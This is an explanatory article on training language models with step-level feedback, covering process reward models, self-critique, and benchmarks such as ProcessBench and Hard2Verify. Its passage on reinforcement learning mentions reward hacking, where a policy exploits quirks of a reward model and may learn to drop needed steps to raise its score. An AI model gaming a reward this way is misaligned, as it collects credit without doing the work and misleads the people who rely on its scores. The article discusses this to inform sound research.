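# Self-critique as a source of step-by-step feedback for training language models

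## What are step labels, and why look for a substitute?

Process supervision trains a language model on step labels, which are a judge's marks on each step of the model's work. Outcome supervision is simpler and uses only whether the final result is right. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same distinction, between rewarding each correct step of reasoning and rewarding only the correct final answer. The first step labels came from people, who are slow and expensive, so researchers now use language models to produce them. Often they use the model being trained, which is called self-critique. Whether self-critique can replace human labels depends on how good the model's judgments are, and on how the model is affected by learning from its errors in judging its own work.

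The policy is the model that writes the solutions and learns from the feedback. A step is one part of its response that a judge marks separately, such as a line of a calculation, a claim in a proof, or an action by an agent (a model that uses tools or websites). A step label marks one step as correct or incorrect. A critic is a model that judges a response or its steps, usually with written reasons. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score every step, typically with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the step is to be correct.

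### A shirt, four steps and one mistake

Suppose a shop cuts the price of an $80 shirt by 25% and then adds 10% tax. The policy is asked what the customer pays, and it answers in four steps.

| Step | What the policy writes | Step label | Label from the final answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The discount is $20. | correct | incorrect |
| 2 | The price is $60. | correct | incorrect |
| 3 | The tax is $8. | incorrect (first error) | incorrect |
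| 4 | The total is $68. | depends on the labelling rule | incorrect |

The correct total is $66, because the tax is 10% of the new price, or $6. Step 3 takes 10% of the old price, so it is the first error, meaning the earliest incorrect step in the solution. The right-hand column shows the weakness of outcome supervision, which penalizes the two correct steps along with the incorrect one because the final answer is wrong.

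Step 4 is hard to label because its arithmetic is correct (sixty plus eight is sixty-eight) but one of the numbers is wrong. In *ProcessBench*, a test of error-finding, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking only for the first error, since the correctness of anything later is debatable. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of harder mathematics, is stricter and counts any step built on an earlier error as incorrect. The same solution can therefore contain one incorrect step or several, so anyone comparing error counts across datasets has to know which rule the labellers followed.

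A solution can also reach the right answer with a wrong step. Suppose the policy writes the same first three steps and then finishes with "$60 plus $8 is $66". The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is correct and outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including the bad tax rule. That rule will give a wrong total the next time the policy adds correctly. A step label would still mark step 3 as wrong.

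A solution can reach the correct final answer and still contain a wrong step, especially on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts examine 1,700 solutions with correct final answers from open models released in 2024 or earlier. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 18.8% of solutions to competition problems from MATH. On two sets of Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. No single model accounted for the pattern.

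### The first human step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems like the one about the shirt. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained something false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer.

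The researchers then labeled every step before the mark as correct, and the marked step and everything after it as incorrect, so a single mark on step 3 of the shirt solution yields four labels. They threw out about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

The study measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step, which Uesato and colleagues call the trace error rate. A model trained only on whether its answers matched the known ones got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate full human solutions. The trace error rates differed more, at 19.8% for the answer-trained model and 11.4% for the imitation-trained one. These ratings are noisy, though. If both raters must agree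 before a step counts as wrong, the rates drop to 7.9% and 4.8%, and if one rater is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The answer-trained model has the higher rate under either rule, but the size of the gap is uncertain. In one especially bad case, the answer-trained model was counting face masks, asserted that "there are 2 days in a day", and still arrived at the correct answer of 12.

Uesato and colleagues then trained two reward models to choose among 96 sampled solutions per problem. The PRM was trained on the human step labels, and the outcome reward model only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. With the imitation-trained policy, the PRM reduced the trace error rate to 3.5% and the outcome reward model to 4.4%, which is close to a tie. More surprisingly, the outcome model's judgements of individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with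 the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can silently work out the whole answer.

So the first study to collect human step labels on this task also gave the first hint that they might not be needed. It is only a hint, because the comparison was uneven: the PRM had far fewer solutions to learn from and started from the outcome model's parameters. Uesato and colleagues also warned that the effect might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The Omni-MATH figure of 51.8% suggests that this assumption is unsafe even in mathematics when the problems are hard.

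The next year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. Annotators marked the steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, neutral or negative. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels, and much of the labelling stops at a solution's first error. Process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision. With the PRM choosing among sampled solutions, the system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems. They also found that each label was considerably more useful under active learning, where researchers choose which solutions the annotators see instead of drawing them at random. PRM800K became the standard human-labelled dataset that later work uses to evaluate machine-written labels.

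The two results are largely compatible. Uesato and colleagues found nearly equal final-answer error on easy problems with few step labels, while Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage on harder problems with a great many. Neither study settles whether the benefit comes from having humans write the labels or from having accurate step labels, whoever writes them. The case for self-critique depends on accuracy being the source of the benefit.

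### What step labels are for

One use is ranking finished solutions. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions and a scorer keeps the one it ranks highest. A common way to score a whole solution is to multiply the scores of its steps, so one low step score can be enough to rule out a solution. If a PRM gives the four steps of the shirt solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60, the product is about 0.06. A sound solution with step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 gets 0.87 and is chosen instead. The same scores can be used to decide when a system should decline to answer. Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems on which its best solution scored lowest, and the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

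Step labels can also drive reinforcement learning, in which the policy changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, continued from there until the solution was complete, and then trained the policy on the result. Later systems more often give the policy the score directly as a reward after each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that final answers provide a sparse signal, and that step scores show which part of a long solution deserves credit. In the 2022 study, though, training against the PRM was only slightly better than training on final answers alone when each policy gave just one answer, with no ranking afterwards. The PRM cut the error rate from 41.1% to 34.4%, and final answers cut it to 35.0%.

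Errors in the labels also do the most harm in reinforcement learning. A PRM predicts whether a step is correct without checking it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes PRMs from programmed tests on this basis, and argues that a learned judge of steps can be gamed just as a learned judge of answers can. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit regular quirks of a PRM and collects reward without reasoning any better. When a PRM is used only to rank solutions, its systematic errors occasionally lead to a bad choice, but training a policy on its scores reinforces behavior that exploits those errors.

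The third and simplest use is finding the mistake. A low score for a whole forty-line proof is little help to a reviewer who wants to know which line to check, so the critic has to identify the faulty step. Code repair also requires locating the error, and the survey describes systems that use step scores to detect faulty intermediate code and then correct it.

### How ProcessBench scores a critic

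Researchers used to rate PRMs mainly by how much they improved best-of-N selection. This tests error-finding only indirectly, because the result depends heavily on the model that writes the solutions, and a PRM can do well by favoring right answers without detecting bad steps. ProcessBench tests error-finding directly, using 3,400 solutions by twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of these, 400 are to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each are to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the critic must identify the first error or report that every step is correct.

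Models break their lines in different places, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redo the paragraph breaks to divide the solutions into steps, and they discarded any solution whose final answer changed. A critic that writes prose can state the number of the faulty step, but a PRM gives only scores, so the tester sets a threshold. For instance, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, which is step 3 with the scores given above for the shirt.

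The headline figure is an F1 score, calculated here as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones, rather than of precision and recall as in statistics textbooks. If a critic checks ten of each, names the right step in six of the flawed solutions and passes nine of the flawless ones, its accuracies are 60% and 90%. Its F1 score is 2 × 60 × 90 / (60 + 90) = 72, a little under the ordinary average of 75. The difference becomes large when the two accuracies are far apart. A critic that approves everything has accuracies of 0% and 100%, which give an average of 50 but an F1 of zero.

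A single overall score can obscure how poorly a PRM finds errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a PRM trained on PRM800K that scored 68.2 on the grade-school part. That score combines 95.3% on flawless solutions with only 53.1% on flawed ones. The PRM rarely raised a false alarm, but it failed to locate the first error in nearly half of the flawed solutions.

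The F1 score gives no credit to a critic that correctly detects an error but places it in step 2 when it is in step 3. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) therefore separates three kinds of failure: passing a flawed solution, rejecting a flawless one, and pointing to the wrong step. The F1 score also measures performance on whole solutions, while training uses judgments of individual steps. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that a critic marks as incorrect, and even a small rate adds up over a solution. At 2% per step, with each step independent, a critic clears a flawless eight-step solution only 85% of the time. The miss rate is the share of incorrect steps that a critic passes as correct. Neither rate can be calculated from the F1 score.

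### Why people cannot label everything

Cost is the obvious reason to look for a substitute, but step labels are also hard to produce. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and required them to pass an exam first. The annotators still hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure of the right approach, which reduced both speed and quality until the researchers supplied reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions.

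Human step labels are therefore less reliable than the phrase suggests. Both ProcessBench and the 2022 DeepMind study gave annotators a worked solution to compare against, but no such solution exists for a problem that nobody has solved. The discarded cases probably include some of the hardest, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that as solutions get longer and tasks approach the limit of expert ability, people can no longer inspect everything a model learns from, and may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

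Step labels have several possible substitutes. Formal proof tools can check steps written in a formal language. Monte Carlo labels estimate a step's correctness by continuing the solution from that point several times and counting how often the known answer appears. A critic reads the step and judges it. This is the most flexible option because it needs neither a formal language nor a known answer, but it also has the least protection against error.

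### Four degrees of "self"

Researchers use "self-critique" and its relatives for quite different arrangements. What separates them is how close the critic is to the policy.

1. The policy judges its own output. The same model, with the same parameters, writes the solution and then gets a second prompt that asks for a verdict on each step. The survey of process reward models cites a method of this kind, Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model both writes and assesses the reasoning.
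2. A copy of the policy, after separate training, acts as judge. The reward models of Uesato and colleagues that worked with the imitation-trained policy were of this type, since they started from its parameters, although their training labels came from people and known answers.
3. A different model of the same family or of similar strength judges. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, mark the steps of solutions by its mathematical relatives.
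4. A stronger outside model judges. In ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, assessed solutions by weaker Qwen and Llama models.

Strictly speaking, only the first two are self-critique. The distance matters because the critic can share the policy's errors. A policy that calculates the tax on the old price is likely to do the same when it checks its work, get $8 again, and approve step 3. Yang and colleagues list such correlated errors as one danger of feedback that relies less and less on independent evidence. A stronger outside model would probably catch the mistake, but then the policy is learning from a better model, and its progress is weak evidence of what it could have taught itself.

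Whichever model does the judging, known answers can add an outside check, meaning information that does not come from the model in training. For example, a team can let the policy judge itself and then keep only the judgments that fit the known result. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their third-degree critic. They kept a solution only when the critic and the Monte Carlo label placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. To assess a claim that a model improved "by its own critique", a reader needs to know which model judged and what its judgments had to agree with.

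ProcessBench scores need the same care, because the test contains little self-critique. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is both a critic and one of the twelve models that wrote the solutions, but it wrote only 254 of the 3,400. Its score therefore mostly measures how well it finds errors in other models' work.

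## How does a model's critique become step labels?

A critic usually gives its judgment as text, which a team must convert into labels or numbers before a policy can learn from it. The team splits the response into steps, prompts the critic, collects its verdicts, discards critiques that look unreliable, and passes on the rest as step labels, rewards or preference pairs. The choices at each stage change the labels even when the critic stays the same.

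### Splitting the response and prompting the critic

The easiest way to split a response into steps is to cut it at every blank line, as Zhang and colleagues did. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GenPRM* that this often cuts too finely, so they start each response with "Step 1:" and let the model continue the numbering. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, first trained their policy to put tags around each step.

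A coarse step can combine correct work with an error. If the shirt solution merges two steps into "The price is $60 and the tax is $8", the combined step is incorrect and the policy loses credit for the correct price. But very fine steps give the critic more chances to mark a correct step as incorrect.

The prompt determines what the critic sees and how it may answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tell the critic to act as a strict judge of mathematics and to reply to each step with only a plus or a minus. Once it has marked a step as incorrect, it must mark every later step as incorrect too, so step 4 of the shirt solution gets a minus.

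A team can also put outside information into the prompt. In *Critique to Verify (2025)*, the researchers give a small model a known correct solution to each problem when they prompt it for critiques. Rahman and colleagues found that providing the known answer helped slightly less than taking a vote over several critiques made without it. Their PRM trained on critiques by a model that had seen the answer had an average F1 score of 66.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for single critiques without the answer and 67.5 for a vote over 16 such critiques. They explain that seeing the answer makes the critic focus on the outcome, so it passes flawed steps when the final answer is right and fails sound steps when the final answer is wrong. If two mistakes in the shirt solution cancel and it ends in $66, a critic that has seen the answer may well approve the bad tax rule.

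### Three forms of verdict

The most familiar form is a written critique that discusses each step and then gives a verdict on it. Writing out the reasons can help the critic find errors. *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge its own solutions, once with written reasons and once with bare step labels. With reasons, the model caught 73.7% of its wrong solutions to a set of MATH problems, compared with 35.9% without. It also raised more false alarms. Of the solutions it flagged, 66.1% were wrong, compared with 80.2% without reasons.

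Rahman and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with their PRM scoring 67.5 on ProcessBench when it gave bare verdicts and 65.7 when it explained them first. Written reasons therefore do not guarantee better verdicts. Their clearer advantage is that a person can check the reasons and a model can use them to revise its work.

The second form needs no written critique. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gadetsky and colleagues show the model a step, read off the probabilities of "+" and "−", and rescale the two so that they add up to 1. They then score each possible location of the first error. For a first error at step j, the score is

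S(j) = log p₁(correct) + … + log pⱼ₋₁(correct) + log pⱼ(incorrect).

If there is no error, the score is the sum of log p(correct) over all the steps. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the scores are easy to turn back into percentages. Suppose the critic gives the four steps of the shirt solution a 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.40 probability of being correct.

| Possibility | Calculation | Probability |
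|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.95 × 0.10 | 0.095 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 | 0.599 |
| First error at step 4 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.154 |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.40 | 0.103 |

The five probabilities add up to 1, apart from rounding, and step 3 has the highest by a clear margin. When the critic reads a step, every earlier step is marked with a plus, so 0.40 is its estimate for step 4 assuming the first three steps are correct.

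This method shows how uncertain the critic is, which a verdict alone does not. In a long solution, however, choosing the most likely outcome can flag a step that the critic rates as probably correct. If the critic gives each of eight steps a 0.8 chance of being correct, the probability of no error is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.20. Step 1 would therefore be flagged, whereas a rule that flags only steps below 0.5 would accept the whole solution.

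The raw probabilities are also not very accurate. When Gadetsky and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in this way, its F1 score was 49.8 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench and 26.6 on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in 19% of the flawed solutions and correctly judged 44% of the flawless ones to be error-free. The researchers got better results by scoring many solutions jointly and training a PRM on the joint score.

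A critic can produce both a written critique and a numerical score for each step. In GenPRM, by Zhao and colleagues, the critic writes an analysis and a short Python program that checks the step, and a computer runs the program. GenPRM then uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the step's score, and can average it over several critiques. Running the program provides an outside check on the arithmetic, but the critic still decides what the program tests.

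In the third form, comparison, the critic sees the problem, the steps so far and two candidates for the next step, and chooses the better one. After "The price is $60", the candidates might be "The tax is $8" and "The tax is $6". Comparing them may be easier than judging either one alone, because the difference directs the critic to the question of which price to tax. But the critic must choose one even when both are wrong. If the candidates were "The tax is $8" and "The tax is $80", it could prefer $8, which would still be incorrect. Comparisons therefore produce preference pairs, which researchers also use as training rewards, but they cannot by themselves label a step correct or incorrect.

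### Discarding doubtful critiques

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same critic can pass a step on one attempt and fail it on the next. To address this, Rahman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write 16 critiques of each solution and took a majority vote on every step. They then kept one critique, chosen at random from those that agreed with the vote on every step. To check the result, they labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single critique.

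Voting only on whether the whole solution was right gave a slightly weaker PRM (66.6 instead of 67.5). In such a vote, two critiques that reject the shirt solution count the same even if one blames step 2 and the other blames step 3.

In these runs the critic was larger than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model that wrote the solutions. Rahman and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 14B model as critic, so it judged its own solutions. Voting over sixteen critiques raised the resulting PRM's score from 61.8 to 65.1, which is higher than the 63.9 from single critiques by the larger model.

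Voting only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a critic wrongly calculates the tax on the old price in 30% of its independent critiques. A majority vote over 15 critiques will then get step 3 wrong only about 5% of the time. If the critic makes the mistake in 70% of its critiques, the vote will get step 3 wrong about 95% of the time, and the wrong label will look more certain than it would from a single critique.

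Catching that kind of mistake takes evidence from another source. Zhang and colleagues compared the critic with Monte Carlo labels. Zhao and colleagues used a similar filter. They measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the known answer, and discarded the whole solution if a judge model disagreed with any of the resulting labels. This removed about 51% of the solutions. The remaining solutions are probably the easier cases, since two very different methods had to agree on every step.

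### Critic-CoT and the known answer

Critic-CoT (2024) is an early example of a simpler filter. The model critiques a solution step by step and, if it finds an error, rewrites the solution from the first faulty step onward. The method then checks the final answer against the known answer to decide whether to keep the critique.

| Original answer | Critique | Revised answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
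| wrong | finds no error | none | discard and try again |
| wrong | finds an error | wrong | discard and try again |
| wrong | finds an error | right | keep the critique and the revision |
| right | finds no error | none | keep the critique |
| right | finds an error | none | discard and try again |

Zheng, Lou and colleagues first used GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger outside model, as the critic and trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the critiques that passed the filter. The trained model then critiqued its own solutions under the same rules, and GPT-4 Turbo took over when the trained model failed too many times. Finally, they trained the original Llama model on both sets of critiques. The second round is self-critique, but it still relies on a stronger model as a fallback, and the filter cannot run without known answers.

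The answer key also lets some bad critiques through. Suppose a critique wrongly blames step 2 of the shirt solution. The model rewrites everything from step 2 onward, happens to calculate the tax on $60 this time, and reaches the correct answer, $66. The filter therefore keeps the critique, and step 2 enters the training data labeled "incorrect" even though it was correct.

Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps cause a more systematic problem. If the two mistakes cancel and the original solution ends in $66, the filter discards any critique that correctly objects to the tax rule and keeps one that approves every step. The critic then learns to overlook bad reasoning whenever the answer is right. Outcome supervision has the same weakness, and step labels were supposed to fix it.

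Zheng, Lou and colleagues examined samples of the surviving critiques by hand. For wrong solutions, 86% of the critiques on GSM8K and 85% on MATH identified both the first error and the reason for it. When the critic approved a solution with the right answer, its approval was justified in every GSM8K case they checked and in 92% of the MATH cases. Approvals would probably be less reliable on Olympiad-level problems, where solutions with right answers more often contain wrong steps.

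The trained critic was more useful for rejecting solutions than for repairing them. Removing the solutions it flagged as wrong before a majority vote over 512 samples raised accuracy on the MATH problems from 65.4% to 68.4%. Using its critiques to revise single solutions raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 57.8%. A version trained on the first round alone caught 93.7% of the wrong solutions, but about a third of the solutions it flagged were correct, and revision lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%.

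### Labels, rewards and pairs

The surviving verdicts can be used directly as training labels for a PRM. Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first error from their Monte Carlo training data, to avoid training the model on labels of doubtful meaning. Verdicts can also produce preference pairs. If the critic passes one of two continuations from the same point and fails the other, the one that passed becomes the preferred example.

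Reinforcement learning needs a number, and Rahman and colleagues describe four ways to get one. The simplest gives the solution 1 or 0 according to the critic's overall verdict. The critic has judged every step before it reaches that verdict, but the policy receives no separate signal for each step. The second adds the step verdicts explicitly:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (overall verdict).

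The shirt solution fails overall, so its reward comes only from the first term. If the critic marks steps 3 and 4 wrong, the reward is 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.2. If it marks step 4 correct because the addition is right, the reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, so this choice of labelling rule raises the reward by 50%.

The third way applies the reward to only some steps. When a solution scores below its group's average, training discourages only the steps the critic marked as incorrect, and when it scores above average, training encourages only the steps marked as correct. The fourth way gives each step its own signal, the sum of the verdicts from that step to the end, and blends it with the overall verdict at a weight of 0.2 to 0.8.

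### One score for a whole solution

Best-of-N selection needs a rule for combining the step scores. For the shirt solution, the product of the critic's probabilities is 0.103, which is also the probability of no error. The minimum rule uses only the lowest score, 0.30, and the last-step rule uses only the final score, 0.40. The choice of rule can change which solution is selected, as three invented candidates show.

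| Candidate | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 | **0.65** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | eight steps, each 0.93 | 0.56 | **0.93** | 0.93 |
| C | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.97** |

Candidate A has the highest product mainly because it is short. Every additional score below 1 lowers the product, so B loses even though each of its steps scores higher than any step in A. Taking the minimum avoids this length penalty but ignores every step except the worst. The last-step rule selects C despite its doubtful second step, which makes sense only if the final score already reflects any earlier error.

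The geometric mean corrects the product for length by taking the nth root of the product of n scores. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the two rules on sets of 32 candidate solutions scored by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. The rules picked different solutions for 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH problems, but their accuracy was nearly the same. Each rule got 447 GSM8K problems right, and on MATH the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369.

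Zheng also gives an example in which leaving out a step raises the product. Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.45. Deleting the third step raises it to 0.65 if the other scores stay the same, even when the argument needs that step. The geometric mean rises less, from 0.82 to 0.87. In practice the PRM would rescore the shortened solution and might lower the other scores. Using the product as a reward could still teach a policy to leave out steps, although Zheng did not test this.

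No rule for combining step scores is best for every process reward model (PRM). *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of PRMs that output probabilities and takes the minimum for PRMs whose scores can be any real number. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the average and the minimum both work well, while the maximum does poorly because one good step cannot make up for an error elsewhere. On problems that include images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) finds the geometric mean best or close to best among five rules. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score suits PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the chance of eventual success, while the product or minimum suits those trained on human or model verdicts. For the PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues, the last step's score and the product differed by at most one percentage point in average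 accuracy.

### Critique that never becomes a label

A critique can also go back to the model that wrote the solution (the solver). Chen (April 2026) tested this in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A critic marks each step as correct, partly correct or incorrect and explains what to change. The solver reads the critique and writes a new solution. The cycle repeats until the critic has no more objections, for at most four rounds. Neither model sees the known answer. The solver is not trained, so anything it gains from the critique does not carry over to the next problem.

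The critic was usually a different, stronger model. In the arrangement closest to self-critique, a GPT-5.4 model set to high reasoning effort judged the work of the same model at low effort. The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench V6 (programming problems). The table gives the solver's percentage accuracy without and with critique.

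| Critic | Solver | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench V6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 models, high effort | same model, low effort | 92.8 → 94.9 | 26.7 → 90.0 | not given → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Nemotron-3-Super | 79.2 → 61.1 | 90.2 → 80.0 | 78.9 → 15.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | GPT-OSS (20B) | 71.5 → 73.2 | 11.7 → 70.0 | 70.0 → 36.3 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | GPT-OSS (20B) | 71.5 → 72.2 | 11.7 → 63.3 | 70.0 → 41.2 |

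Of the eleven cases with a baseline, six improved and five got worse. The paper's text reverses these counts, but its own figures show six gains. The results overstate the method's benefit because each is the best score from four round limits, chosen using the test questions themselves. Each result also comes from a single run, and the 2.1-point gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to about four questions.

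Chen reports that accuracy on AIME rose from 26.7% to 90.0% with self-critique, but also that a vote over five solutions by the same solver, with no critic, reached 88.9%. The vote result is hard to reconcile with the baseline. At 26.7% accuracy, five attempts contain an average of only 1.3 right answers per problem, and an answer needs at least two votes to win outright. The baseline was probably too low for some reason unrelated to critique, in which case most of the 63-point gain is not due to the critic.

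Chen argues that the detail of the critique is what matters, because step-by-step critique beat critique of the final answer by 8.5 to 12.1 points with the same critic. But the critic received the whole solution when critiquing steps and only the answer when critiquing final answers, so part of the advantage may come from the extra information.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 between the gain and how much more accurate the critic is than the solver, but recalculating it from all eleven cases gives about 0.64. GLM-5.1's critiques lowered the score of the solver, Nemotron-3-Super, on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, even though GLM-5.1 was the more accurate model on both.

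All three programming results with a baseline were far worse with critique. Chen argues that many programming errors appear only when the program runs, so a critic that only reads the code cannot see them. The fall from 78.9% to 15.4% suggests that the process also broke working programs, since missed errors would explain only a lack of improvement. Chen says one reason extra rounds can hurt is overcorrection, in which the critic objects to a correct step and the solver changes it. Chen proposes running the program on test cases and adding the results to the critique, which would give the critic an outside check.

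## How well do models find wrong steps, including their own?

Every method of turning critiques into labels depends on the critic's accuracy. The simplest critic to test is a general-purpose model prompted without extra training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores for five such critics on ProcessBench, where a critic must identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none.

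| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | 85.3 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |

Surprisingly, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, beats two much newer models by more than eight points. It works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and the newer models may not have been able to reason for as long. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Thinking version of Qwen3-4B scores below the Instruct version. GPT-5.4-Instruct also scores more than 20 points lower on Omni-MATH than on the grade-school problems, while o1-mini scores about 11 points lower. A score of 100 is unrealistic on the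 harder parts, since the human annotators often disagreed about those solutions.

### Olympiad proofs are much harder to check

ProcessBench has become a fairly easy test. Its solutions come from models of 2024 or earlier, and about nine in ten of its problems have a short final answer, so a critic can solve the problem itself and compare answers. *Hard2Verify*, which a team at Salesforce published in October 2025, uses newer models and gives critics fewer final answers to compare. The team took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs in numbered steps. After filtering out badly formed responses, the team had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended problems.

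Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled the steps, and each solution went through three further rounds of review. The annotators marked a step incorrect if it was false, rested on an earlier error, or claimed more than the proof had established. They labelled 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 4 out of 72. The annotators could consult language models, so the labels are not completely independent of the kind of system being tested.

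The team then ran 29 critics on the set, both prompted models and PRMs. The table shows the results for seven of them, converted into false-alarm and miss rates. The last column is the F1 score for locating the first error, calculated as in ProcessBench.

| Critic | False-alarm rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 21.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9 | 21.4 | 52.5 |
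| gpt-oss-120B | 5.5 | 38.3 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5 | 56.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 10.5 | 77.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 85.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1.6 | 89.9 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 was the best critic on all three of the benchmark's tasks, with F1 scores of 89.5 for accepting or rejecting whole solutions, 85.8 for labelling every step, and 69.7 for finding the first error. The first two tasks are probably easier because most steps after the first error also count as wrong, so a critic can label many of them correctly without knowing exactly where that error is.

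Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger PRM from Zhang and colleagues, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 here. The team seems to have scored it on about half the data, because its percentages fit a set of 18 flawless and 82 flawed solutions. That difference is too small to explain a 41-point drop. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5. It found the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

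The weak critics all fail by accepting nearly every step, right or wrong. As critics get weaker, their false-alarm rate falls towards zero and their miss rate rises towards 100%. Critics that are better at solving hard problems also tend to be better at checking steps, and *Hard2Verify* suggests that a critic may need some minimum solving ability before it can check a proof at all.

By the rates above, about 14% of the steps that GPT-5 passes are wrong, compared with about 40% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Across the whole set, 42% of steps are wrong, so a policy trained on Llama's approvals would get almost no information about which steps of an olympiad proof are sound.

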